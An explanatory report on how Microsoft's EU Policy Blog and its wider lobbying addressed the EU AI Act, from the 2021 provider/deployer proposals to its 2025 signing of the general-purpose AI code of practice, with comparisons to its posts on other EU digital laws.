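# The Microsoft EU Policy Blog and Microsoft's positions on the EU AI Act

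## What is the Microsoft EU Policy Blog, and how does it write about EU digital law?

The Microsoft EU Policy Blog is a website where Microsoft comments on the European Union's digital laws and on technology policy in Europe. Microsoft has published there since at least March 2017. The company's European Government Affairs team runs the blog and handles Microsoft's dealings with the EU institutions and national governments. Its leader, Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde, is a competition lawyer who has worked at Microsoft for almost two decades. Microsoft states in *About this Blog* that the blog's purpose is to take part in a wider public discussion of the digital questions that matter for Europe. It also describes Linde's task there as strengthening its relations with the EU institutions and helping policymakers to "adapt smart legislation". Because this is a lobbyist's task, the blog is best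 read as the public part of Microsoft's lobbying.

Who signs a post depends on its subject. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signs the posts that make large promises and some of the replies to critics. Specialists write about narrower matters. The chief privacy officer wrote about where customers' data is stored, and the head of the Digital Markets Act unit wrote about that law. Linde has signed posts on competition, deepfakes and accessibility. Many other posts carry only the byline "Microsoft Corporate Blogs".

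Microsoft also has a company-wide policy blog, Microsoft On the Issues, which carries posts about both Washington and Brussels. In May 2025, for instance, it published a piece on strengthening American computing in the "AI race". The two blogs share some posts, and the date on the EU blog can be later than the date of first publication. *One year on*, by Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa and one of its deputy general counsels (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reviewed a set of promises to Europe. It appeared on On the Issues on 29 April 2026 and on the EU blog on 21 May.

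### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, designed it to govern what people do with AI more than the technology as such. "We are regulating the use of AI systems," the Commission official Lucilla Sioli told a panel in May 2021, according to Microsoft's *Will the EU’s planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?*

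The rules therefore get stricter as the use gets riskier. Some uses are illegal, including social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. High-risk systems are legal, but only under detailed conditions. These are AI systems used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, or as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A third group is subject to transparency rules, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other uses, like spam filters, carry few or no duties under the Act.

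The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses it for hiring. The software company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Before selling the program, it must test it, document it, manage its risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the program performs and have a competent person oversee it. Microsoft is a provider when it sells its assistant Copilot and a deployer when it uses AI on its own staff. Its customers can also become providers when they build their own systems on Azure, its cloud service. The division of responsibility therefore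 affects Microsoft's business, and the company returns to it throughout its comments on the Act.

The AI Act is a law about uses, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot know every use in advance, because the model can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into many products. Lawmakers therefore gave these models separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation, pass information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning risk on a large scale, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.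 The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts AI to a banned use risks a fine of up to 7% of its global revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). Microsoft has written the bans into its internal Restricted Use Policy, changed its contracts and set up working groups of lawyers, engineers and policy staff to prepare for the rest of the Act.

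The timetable has changed once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, and its AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. This amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added a ban, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The current dates are as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
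|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties; most duties of openness |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on "nudification" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
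| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses such as recruitment (before the amendment: 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are safety parts of regulated products (before: 2 August 2027) |

### How often the AI Act is the subject

The blog seldom writes about the AI Act. Its archive shows nine posts to a page, and a post from 4 June 2021 is the last one on the tenth page, which makes roughly ninety posts in five years. At least four of these are about the AI Act: a report on a panel discussion in June 2021, a comment on the Commission's draft in September 2021, an essay by Smith in June 2023, and a post on compliance in January 2025 by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. An interview with Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, which Microsoft published on 25 May 2021 with a title about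 regulating AI in the EU, could be added to the list, but Linde signed none of these pieces.

The posts also cluster in time. In June 2020, Microsoft responded to the Commission's first policy paper on AI. After the Commission published its draft law in April 2021, Microsoft published posts on responsible AI, standards and regulation on four consecutive days in May, and more over the summer. Posts on the subject then became rare. Smith's essay came out while Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text, and Crampton's less than three weeks before the first bans applied. Since then, the rules for general-purpose models have started to apply, the code of practice has been published and the Digital Omnibus has changed the law. The blog's front page lists twelve titles from April 2025 onwards, the newest dated 18 August 2026, and none of them mentions the AI Act, the code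 or the Omnibus.

AI comes up throughout the blog, but judging by their titles, the nine posts that Microsoft tagged "AI" between August 2023 and January 2026 deal with topics such as workers' skills, sustainability, accessibility, cybersecurity and deepfakes in elections. Elsewhere the company writes about cloud computing, data storage, carbon removal and the war in Ukraine. Microsoft has also been posting less often. It published nine posts in three and a half months in the summer of 2021, but took almost a year, from March 2024 to February 2025, to publish another nine. The slower pace leaves less room for any one law, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft still wrote about quantum technology and datacentre design in the autumn of 2025.

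### How Microsoft writes about other EU laws

The blog has few posts on the AI Act, so its posts on other laws are a better guide to how Microsoft uses it. The tone varies with whether a law already binds Microsoft, whether a regulator has an open case against the company, and whether the law's text can still change.

When a law is settled and binds Microsoft, the posts are compliance notices. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other harms, and its heaviest duties fall on services with more than 45 million users in the EU. These include Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and its professional network, LinkedIn. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global turnover. Microsoft published an update on its compliance on 25 August 2023, the day those duties began to apply to the first large platforms. The Digital Markets Act limits how far the largest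 platforms, or "gatekeepers", may favour their own products. The Commission named Microsoft a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn in September 2023. That November, Microsoft described the changes to Windows it was testing, and it announced its compliance measures on 7 March 2024, the deadline for complying.

To comply with the Digital Markets Act, Microsoft agreed to let Windows 11 users in Europe uninstall its browser Edge and its search engine Bing and turn off advertisements, Windows Central reported. It also had to ask people's consent before combining their personal data across its services. At a public workshop on the law, Microsoft's representatives said that a meaningful share of members had agreed but that a share of LinkedIn members had not, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft's second DMA compliance workshop* (2025). When people refuse, Microsoft loses data that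 it could otherwise use for advertising and other purposes. Microsoft had supported the law before it was final, and in December 2021 it published a post titled *Let's stay focused and make the Digital Markets Act effective*. Microsoft competes with Google and Apple, so it had something to gain from a law that would bind them as well.

When a regulator or rival complains about Microsoft, the company uses the blog to offer concessions. For example, in a post signed by Linde on 16 May 2025, Microsoft proposed commitments on Teams, its program for meetings and chat. EU competition law forbids a dominant company from using its strength in one market to shut rivals out of another, and the Commission suspected Microsoft of doing this by selling Teams together with its Office programs. Microsoft risked a fine of up to 10% of its turnover. It had tried to settle the matter in August 2023 by selling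 the two separately in Europe, but this did not satisfy the Commission. Microsoft improved its 2025 offer, and that September the Commission made it legally binding and closed the case without a fine.

Smith had done something similar in May 2022. European cloud companies had complained that Microsoft's licence terms made it expensive to run its software on their machines, and some had gone to the Commission. Smith responded with a speech in Brussels and a long post setting out concessions. In the Platform Law Blog's *Embracing rather than fighting digital regulation* (2022), a listener who liked the message took its purpose to be making amends. The writer also suspected that Amazon, the largest cloud provider, was behind the complaints.

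Microsoft's promises to Europe do not stem from a single case or law. On 30 April 2025, during a tariff dispute between the United States and the EU, Microsoft announced five "European digital commitments", again under Smith's name. European governments had begun to ask what would happen to their computer systems if the US government ordered an American company to cut them off. Microsoft acknowledged its own interest in the matter, saying its business was "critically dependent on sustaining the trust of customers, countries, and governments". It promised to raise its datacentre capacity in Europe by 40% within two years and to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could continue the services if Microsoft lost in court, and to respect European law even where it disagreed. A few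 days later, PYMNTS reported that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, had cited Microsoft's stance on compliance as a constructive example.

A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reported results in *One year on*. Microsoft's promise to go to court was now in contracts with European governments and the Commission. A board made up only of European nationals oversaw the company's European activities, and European staff had to approve and monitor remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems with European customers' data. The report repeats the plan for 40% more capacity but gives no figure for how much of it Microsoft has built, and it does not mention the Swiss copies of the code. In 2025 Microsoft had also said it would hire an independent auditor to check its commitments, but the outside validation cited in the report is a ranking of cloud platforms by the market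 research firm Forrester.

Kelly, in *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*, raised the harder problem that the Cloud Act, an American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. At a hearing in France in 2025, Microsoft had conceded that it "cannot guarantee" that French customers' data would stay out of US authorities' reach. Microsoft's promise to go to court has some value, but it could lose.

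Neither the April 2025 post nor the progress report mentions the AI Act, and the progress report names no EU law at all. In the post, Microsoft named competition law, the Digital Markets Act and three cybersecurity laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which it called a "new gold standard". That law sets security requirements for digital products, and Microsoft had some reason to favor it because it sells security services. It had already declared its full support for the law in Microsoft's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). The post leaves out the AI Act even though much of it is about AI and it came out three months after the Act's first bans took effect and three months before the duties for general-purpose models.

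Openly pressuring lawmakers is Microsoft's least common approach, and its posts on child safety are the clearest example. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic messages. From 2021, a temporary exemption allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. The usual method is hash matching, in which software turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026, and negotiations to extend it had broken down, partly because some lawmakers worried about privacy. Microsoft's *EU lawmakers must act now to ensure the continued protection of children* (2026), written on behalf of several technology companies, uses the word "irresponsible" twice in a few paragraphs. On the day the exemption ended, Microsoft issued a joint statement with Google, Meta and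 Snap, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), whose title also includes the phrase "European Union inaction". Microsoft's *Our Continued Commitment to Safety* (2020), about an earlier gap in the law, had said only that regulators were "actively wrestling" with privacy and safety.

The four companies added that they would continue taking voluntary action, writing only that the lapse "clouds the legal certainty" of their work. This was a bolder step than the wording suggests. According to *'Irresponsible failure'*, published by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights online abuse images, scanning had become illegal, while the companies remained liable under the Digital Services Act for removing illegal content from their services. Microsoft therefore had its own legal risk to consider, as well as children's safety, when it announced publicly that it would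 carry on. Almost 250 child rights organisations shared its concern, which made the choice easier. The companies got most of what they wanted in July. Parliament backed a narrower exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The member states then adopted a temporary regime that runs until 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

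Microsoft can also oppose a text more politely, and its posts on e-Evidence show how. The e-Evidence rules let the authorities of one EU country order a service provider in another to preserve or hand over data for a criminal case, without a formal request from government to government, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence package takes effect today* explains. Microsoft holds a great deal of such data and would receive the orders. Two of its lobbyists, Frank and Cossette (2019), in *E-Evidence*, supported the Commission's proposal in principle but had "serious reservations" about the version of the Council, where the member states negotiate. They asked for four changes:

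- Providers should be free to tell the person concerned about an order, unless a judge forbids it.
- The country where that person lives should be able to invoke its own protections.
- Providers should have a right to contest unlawful or excessive orders.
- Police should have to use the EU procedure in cross-border cases, so that they could not avoid its safeguards by using national law.

Frank and Cossette also argued that the second change would impose little burden, because only around 7% of the demands Microsoft received concerned someone in another member state.

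The rules took effect on 18 August 2026, and Wallin Bureau welcomed them the same day in *e-Evidence*, on behalf of the same team. The post praises the law's safeguards and calls on the member states to defend them, but does not say which of the four demands Microsoft won. It ends with a new request for an agreement between the EU and the United States, which Microsoft needs because an American company with data in Europe can face conflicting orders from both.

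The first detailed post on the AI Act, Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021), is similarly polite. In it, the company supports the "vision and direction" of the draft, warns that too prescriptive a law could hold back AI in Europe, and then lists the changes it would like.

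## What did Microsoft ask for while the AI Act was being written?

Microsoft published an unsigned post, *A Balancing Act*, on 16 September 2021, almost five months after the Commission's draft. The post summarises a longer response to the Commission's consultation and makes three requests.

Microsoft asked lawmakers to consider who was "best suited" to meet each duty in the AI Act. The draft had two main roles, the provider and the "user" who applied a system at work, and it put most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. Microsoft proposed adding the role of "deployer". It also wanted the binding articles to mention "technology suppliers", which it found only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

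Microsoft also considered many of the requirements too prescriptive. It wanted the law to set outcomes for high-risk systems and processes for the companies responsible for them, but to let companies choose how to meet these requirements. The post gives no example of an overly prescriptive requirement, so this request is hard to assess.

Microsoft's remaining request concerned post-market monitoring, which means checking how a product performs after its sale. The draft gave this job to the provider, but Microsoft wanted it done "closest to its uses". It traced the problem to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product-safety laws, which the Commission had used for the AI Act. That template suits a lift or a toy, which leaves the factory finished and with one purpose, better than a cloud service, which customers build into their own software.

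In December 2020, BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft founded, had already proposed dividing responsibility between AI developers and AI deployers. BSA's *AI for Europe* based this division on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller carries most of the responsibility. In BSA's version, the customer would have the controller's role and a company like Microsoft would have the processor's.

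### The restaurant

Microsoft explained its proposal with the example of a restaurant that uses a text-analysis service. The restaurant first uses it to find positive customer reviews, where little can go wrong. It then uses the same service to search job applicants' CVs for key words and help draw up a shortlist. At this stage, somebody can miss out on a job because of a fault in the software or a badly chosen key word. The supplier may not know how the restaurant is using the service.

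In both cases, Microsoft's scheme would require the supplier to test the service, be open about how it works and have internal procedures for developing it responsibly. The restaurant would have few or no obligations when using the service for reviews. When using it for CVs, the restaurant would be the deployer of a high-risk system and would have to protect the applicants and monitor the service in use. The post does not list the protections, but they would presumably include having a person check the shortlist.

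The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 uses the term "deployer", but defines it almost word for word as the draft defined "user", so Microsoft got a clearer name for an actor who was already there. The deployer has more duties than the draft's user did, though still fewer than the provider. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a deployer must follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, see to the quality of the data it feeds in, and suspend use and tell the others concerned if a risk appears. An employer must also inform its workers. Public authorities, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, according to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

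Under the Act, a customer who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*. The draft's version of this rule covered only systems that were already high-risk, so Microsoft had identified a real gap with its restaurant example. If Microsoft sells a general text-analysis service and the restaurant uses it to analyse CVs, then on a plain reading the restaurant must manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database.

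Microsoft would no longer be the provider of that system. It would still have to give the restaurant the information and technical help it needs, unless it had clearly said that customers must not turn the service into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of service could therefore leave the restaurant with all the provider's duties but without Microsoft's documents. If Microsoft advertised the service for screening applicants, Microsoft would be the provider and the restaurant only a deployer.

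This is stricter for the restaurant than anything in Microsoft's post. It is untested, since the duties for recruitment systems start in December 2027. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns companies in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) to expect such changes of purpose and the new duties that come with them. According to CERRE, the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain in June 2026.

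The AI Act did not adopt Microsoft's position on monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data on its high-risk system for as long as the system is in use. Deployers monitor the system in their own workplace and report problems to the provider.

Microsoft's request for less prescriptive rules had mixed results. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset meets, and the adopted text adds "to the best extent possible". The main requirements are still mandatory, but a company that follows the EU's technical standards is presumed to meet them. Many others had also complained about the data rule, so the change is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence.

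### General-purpose AI in 2022

The restaurant's text-analysis service is a simple example of software with many uses. By 2022, lawmakers were arguing about much more powerful general-purpose AI systems, for which the Commission's draft had no rules. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, proposed some, including a duty for suppliers to check their own systems. A supplier would have had to meet certain high-risk requirements if customers could use its system in a high-risk way, even if the supplier had never intended that use.

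*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) uses documents from freedom of information requests to reconstruct the lobbying that followed. It was published by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU. Some of the documents are older than the blog post. On 26 April 2021, five days after the Commission presented its draft, Microsoft asked for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front". It also asked where the law would put Europe in relation to the United States and to China, where AI was less regulated. In July, Microsoft discussed the law's possible effects on start-ups and small companies with the head of the Commission department that had drafted it. The September post also discussed balance but did not mention China.

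In September 2022, BSA circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because the duties would then fall on the small companies. Microsoft also lobbied Parliament directly, and by mid-January 2023 members had recorded 14 meetings with the company about AI, half as many as with Google.

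The bluntest document is an open letter sent to three Czech ministers in November 2022, when the Czech Republic chaired the Council. It said there was "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section on GPAI", meaning general-purpose AI. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) shows that the letter came from an industry federation's AI platform, together with companies and universities. Perrigo's Time article, *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (2023), describes it as an industry letter that Microsoft co-signed, which is more accurate than Schyns's description of it as Microsoft's own. Microsoft declined to comment to Time.

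The letter uses the same reasoning as the restaurant example but reaches a stronger conclusion. According to the letter, customers could put a general-purpose system to hundreds or thousands of uses, and its supplier could not anticipate them all. It therefore proposed that the direct legal duties fall on deployers, who could ask suppliers for help by contract. A deployer could demand such a contract only if the supplier had agreed to provide the system for a high-risk use.

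In December 2022 the Council decided that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. Schyns counts this delay as a win for the technology companies. But the Czech letter had asked the Council not to leave the matter to the Commission, because that would prolong the uncertainty.

### Who has the knowledge, and who pays?

Microsoft is right that the restaurant knows it is screening CVs, what job it is filling and whether anyone reads the applications that the software rejects. Its supplier often knows none of this. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, made a similar point when she told Perrigo that large language models have no inherent use, so a law that sorts AI by its uses is hard to apply to them.

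But Toner also said that even the people who make these models don't know everything they can do, and a restaurant is unlikely to find out. Critics of the industry's position told Time that only the developers know how they trained a model and can change it. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, argued that general-purpose models have their own risks and pass them on to the products built on them. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called for rules "throughout the product life cycle".

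The appeal to knowledge is weakest for monitoring. If the text-analysis service rejected women ten percentage points more often than men, a restaurant with forty applicants a year could not tell that gap from chance. A supplier that gathered results from a thousand customers could, and it could then correct the fault for all of them.

A supplier can also test its software for bias once and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas a thousand restaurants would have to pay for a thousand tests, and most of those tests would be poor. Contracts don't solve this, because a restaurant has no power to negotiate with Microsoft. In its 2021 comments to the Council of the European Union, Belgium asked whether companies could settle responsibility by contract, and warned that all of it might then fall on the user.

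It makes sense to divide the duties according to what each party knows, and the 2021 post mostly does this by leaving testing and transparency with the supplier. The same reasoning is weak support for the post's position on monitoring, and weaker still for the Czech letter. A supplier's knowledge of its own software does not depend on whether a customer has negotiated a contract. Here the proposal mainly moves cost from the supplier to the customer.

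The two roles may also be too few. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four: the provider of the underlying model, the company that adapts it, the company that builds it into a product, and the deployer. Microsoft was right in 2021 that the supply chain was more complicated than the draft allowed for.

### Brad Smith's proposals of June 2023

By mid-2023, Microsoft was asking for rules on the models themselves. As recently as March, it had told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications" rather than the technology, according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament, recalled that Microsoft's ethics team had argued that month for voluntary commitments.

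Two months later came Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a five-point plan written largely for Washington. It called for new regulation and licensing of highly capable models, preferably under a new government agency. Smith presented a European version in Brussels on 29 June, two weeks after Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, kept the five points:

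- Governments should build on existing safety frameworks. When public authorities in the EU buy high-risk systems, they could require suppliers to prove through third-party audits that they follow international standards.
- AI that controls power grids, water systems or traffic should have "safety brakes", which let people stop it in an emergency. Operators would have to test such systems regularly and run them only in licensed datacentres.
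- The law should treat applications, models and datacentres separately, with duties for "a defined class of highly capable foundation models". Companies should also know their customers, as banks must when they check for money laundering.
- People should be able to tell when they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made, and academic researchers should have better access to computing power.
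- Governments and companies should work together on the social problems that AI brings.

Smith also proposed that the G7 group of rich democracies agree on a voluntary international code to apply until binding laws took effect. He told Euronews the same day that he expected such a code to become mandatory, "and that will be a good thing" (Pitchers, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*).

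Smith was more cautious about licences in the EU than Microsoft had been in the US. Microsoft's American plan calls for "new regulations and licensing" of the models, but the matching sentence in the European post says only "new regulations". Near the end, the post proposes licences for models as part of the G7 code, so Smith did not directly ask the EU to put them in the AI Act.

The principle behind the proposals had also changed. In 2021 Microsoft wanted to hold accountable those closest to the people a system might affect, which in practice meant its customers. Two years later, Smith wrote of those closest to "relevant decisions on design, deployment, and use", which also covers developers, since they make decisions on design. Microsoft had also wanted in 2021 to move the duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale closer to the customer. Smith now said that Microsoft "fully" supported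 giving developers that duty, but he did not explain the reversal.

Smith did give a reason for the new rules on models, citing what Microsoft had learned from a year of work with the most advanced ones. Microsoft also had a tactical reason. In March, Parliament's negotiators had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products. Duties for a small class of models were better for the company than that proposal.

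| Smith's proposal | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Duties for a defined class of highly capable models | Yes, for models with systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties |
| Licences for models and datacentres | None. Providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, but need no permission to release them |
| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | No separate regime. People must be able to stop any high-risk system safely |
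| "Know your customer" checks | None |
| Third-party audits in public procurement | None. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that they find is unregistered |
| Voluntary international code | Outside the Act. The G7 published one in October 2023, without licensing |

The Commission's draft of April 2021 already required that people be able to stop a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something like it, two years before Smith proposed a safety brake. A match between a Microsoft proposal and the Act is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the text.

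Licensing was the boldest proposal on the list, and Microsoft could have complied with it more easily than most companies. It already had the lawyers, security staff and datacentres that a licence would probably require, while a new competitor would have had to pay for them first.

### The papers of autumn 2023

While Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text, Microsoft sent the member states position papers that were much more specific than Smith's post. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the duties for foundation models and to exempt models that were not on the market. It called the disclosure of copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome", and it wanted companies to report on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact. Smith's post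 mentions none of these requests. It does call for third-party audits, but of high-risk systems that public authorities buy, so it does not contradict the request about independent experts.

Microsoft may have contradicted itself on transparency. In June, Smith had "fully" supported telling people when they are dealing with AI and making AI-generated content easy to identify. According to the Observatory, Microsoft asked in its papers to limit the transparency rules to "image, audio and video", which would exclude the text that chatbots write. The quoted words fit content labelling better than the duty to disclose a chatbot, so Microsoft may have objected only to labels on text, though that still falls short of what Smith had supported.

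In another paper, dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Four days later, news came out that the negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Microsoft may have had inside knowledge, as the Observatory concludes, but the request is weak evidence of it because Smith had publicly asked for a defined class of highly capable models in June.

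Parliament wanted to let providers opt out of the high-risk category if they judged that their system posed no significant risk and notified the authorities. Microsoft supported the exemption but wanted to drop the notification, so that companies would keep their assessments and show them only on request. The 2024 Act allows an exemption on narrower conditions. The provider must document its assessment and show it on request, and must also register the system.

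Microsoft lost on several other points. The final Act kept the duties on copyright and training data, extended the marking of AI-generated content to text, and applied the rules for general-purpose models to more than the most capable ones, with exceptions for open-source models. In Microsoft's favour, Article 55 does not require independent experts, and the technical documentation must cover a model's energy consumption but not its wider environmental impact.

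Even these results are hard to attribute to Microsoft. The US government had also suggested weakening the requirement for independent experts. France, which had its own start-ups to protect, thought Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models were too strict. By November, France, Germany and Italy, which all had votes in the Council, were reportedly resisting any regulation of these models.

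## How has Microsoft responded to the Act's general-purpose AI rules and the code of practice?

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's responsible AI chief, described the company's preparations for the AI Act in *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act*, which appeared on the EU Policy Blog on 15 January 2025. Much of the post is about the Act's first bans.

Microsoft first had to find out whether any product already on the market might fall under a ban. Its staff wrote screening questions and sent them to engineering teams through the company's internal AI review software. Experts read the answers and followed up with the teams when something was unclear. Teams working on new AI systems now have to answer the same questions. Besides writing the bans into its internal policy, Microsoft was preparing guidance to keep salespeople from marketing a general-purpose product for a banned use.

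The Generative AI Code of Conduct, part of Microsoft's contracts with customers, now expressly forbids social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result. This gives Microsoft grounds to act against a customer, but Crampton did not explain how the company would detect a breach. Microsoft had also been among the first to sign the three core pledges of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that the AI Office set up for companies willing to prepare early. Signatories promise to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and teach their staff about AI, most of which the Act would soon require anyway.

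On the day of the post, Bloomberg Law reported that Microsoft was asking the EU to clarify what developers must do to stop their customers from breaking the new rules. It cited the post "and other materials". The request must have been clearer in the other materials, because Crampton wrote only that Microsoft would "seek clarity on open questions". Many companies fine-tune finished models by training them further on their own data, and one open question she named was how much fine-tuning would turn a customer into a provider with a provider's duties. As in 2021, Microsoft's main concern was how responsibility is divided between itself and its customers.

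Crampton counted more than 60 sets of guidelines, standards and other secondary rules that would settle how the Act works in practice, and she called the period a "key window of opportunity" to influence them. Alongside its information on compliance, her post encouraged customers to approach policymakers too.

### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models was one of those 60 efforts, and Microsoft took part in the consultations on it. The Act sets out providers' duties in general terms, and the code adds detail, such as how to assess and reduce systemic risk under Article 55. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It went through three drafts and missed its original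 date of May 2025, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

The code has three chapters, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains which providers each one concerns.

| Chapter | Whom it concerns | What signatories mainly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | To document the model on a standard form, for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model |
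| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | To have a copyright policy and, for instance, to respect websites' machine-readable refusals when collecting data |
| Safety and Security | Only providers of models with systemic risk | To write a risk framework, evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents |

The safety chapter also restores a role for independent experts, which Microsoft had lobbied to keep out of the Act. A provider must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate its most capable models. It can skip this if it cannot find suitable evaluators, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process.

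Signing the code creates no new legal duties. It gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies with the Act, because the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that a company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. A company can also sign only part of the code, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

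Corporate Europe Observatory objected in 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting of the code, while civil society groups had far less direct contact with those experts. The Commission had announced the workshops openly. It said it held them because providers were the code's main addressees, and that the other participants would receive minutes.

This access had some justification, since only the providers know how they test their models and how much work a given form would take to fill in. But they also had the strongest interest in a weak code, and a rights group that only reads the minutes can't answer a company's argument while the author is still in the room. It is harder to say what the access achieved, because the requirement for outside evaluators survived and Meta found even the final text unacceptable.

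### Microsoft's signature

The final code came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties for new general-purpose models began to apply. On 18 July, Brad Smith said it was "likely we will sign" but that Microsoft still had to read the documents, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Smith also welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with companies. Meta refused to sign the same day. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

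Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the code of practice. Microsoft had signed by the next morning, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Nanna-Louise Linde said on LinkedIn that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support the European AI industry and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law" (quoted in CIO Dive, 2025). She added that the AI Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification".

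Google was more critical than Linde in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, warning that both the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. It was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Linde's only reservation was about the Act, and she named no specific provision.

The two companies may have disagreed less than these statements suggest. Google develops the models behind its main AI products, so every clause of the code affects it directly. Microsoft's best-known AI products relied heavily on OpenAI's models in 2025, and a signatory's commitments cover only the models for which it is the provider. Signing therefore placed a smaller burden on Microsoft. It was also consistent with Smith's promise in April 2025 to respect European law even where Microsoft disagreed with it.

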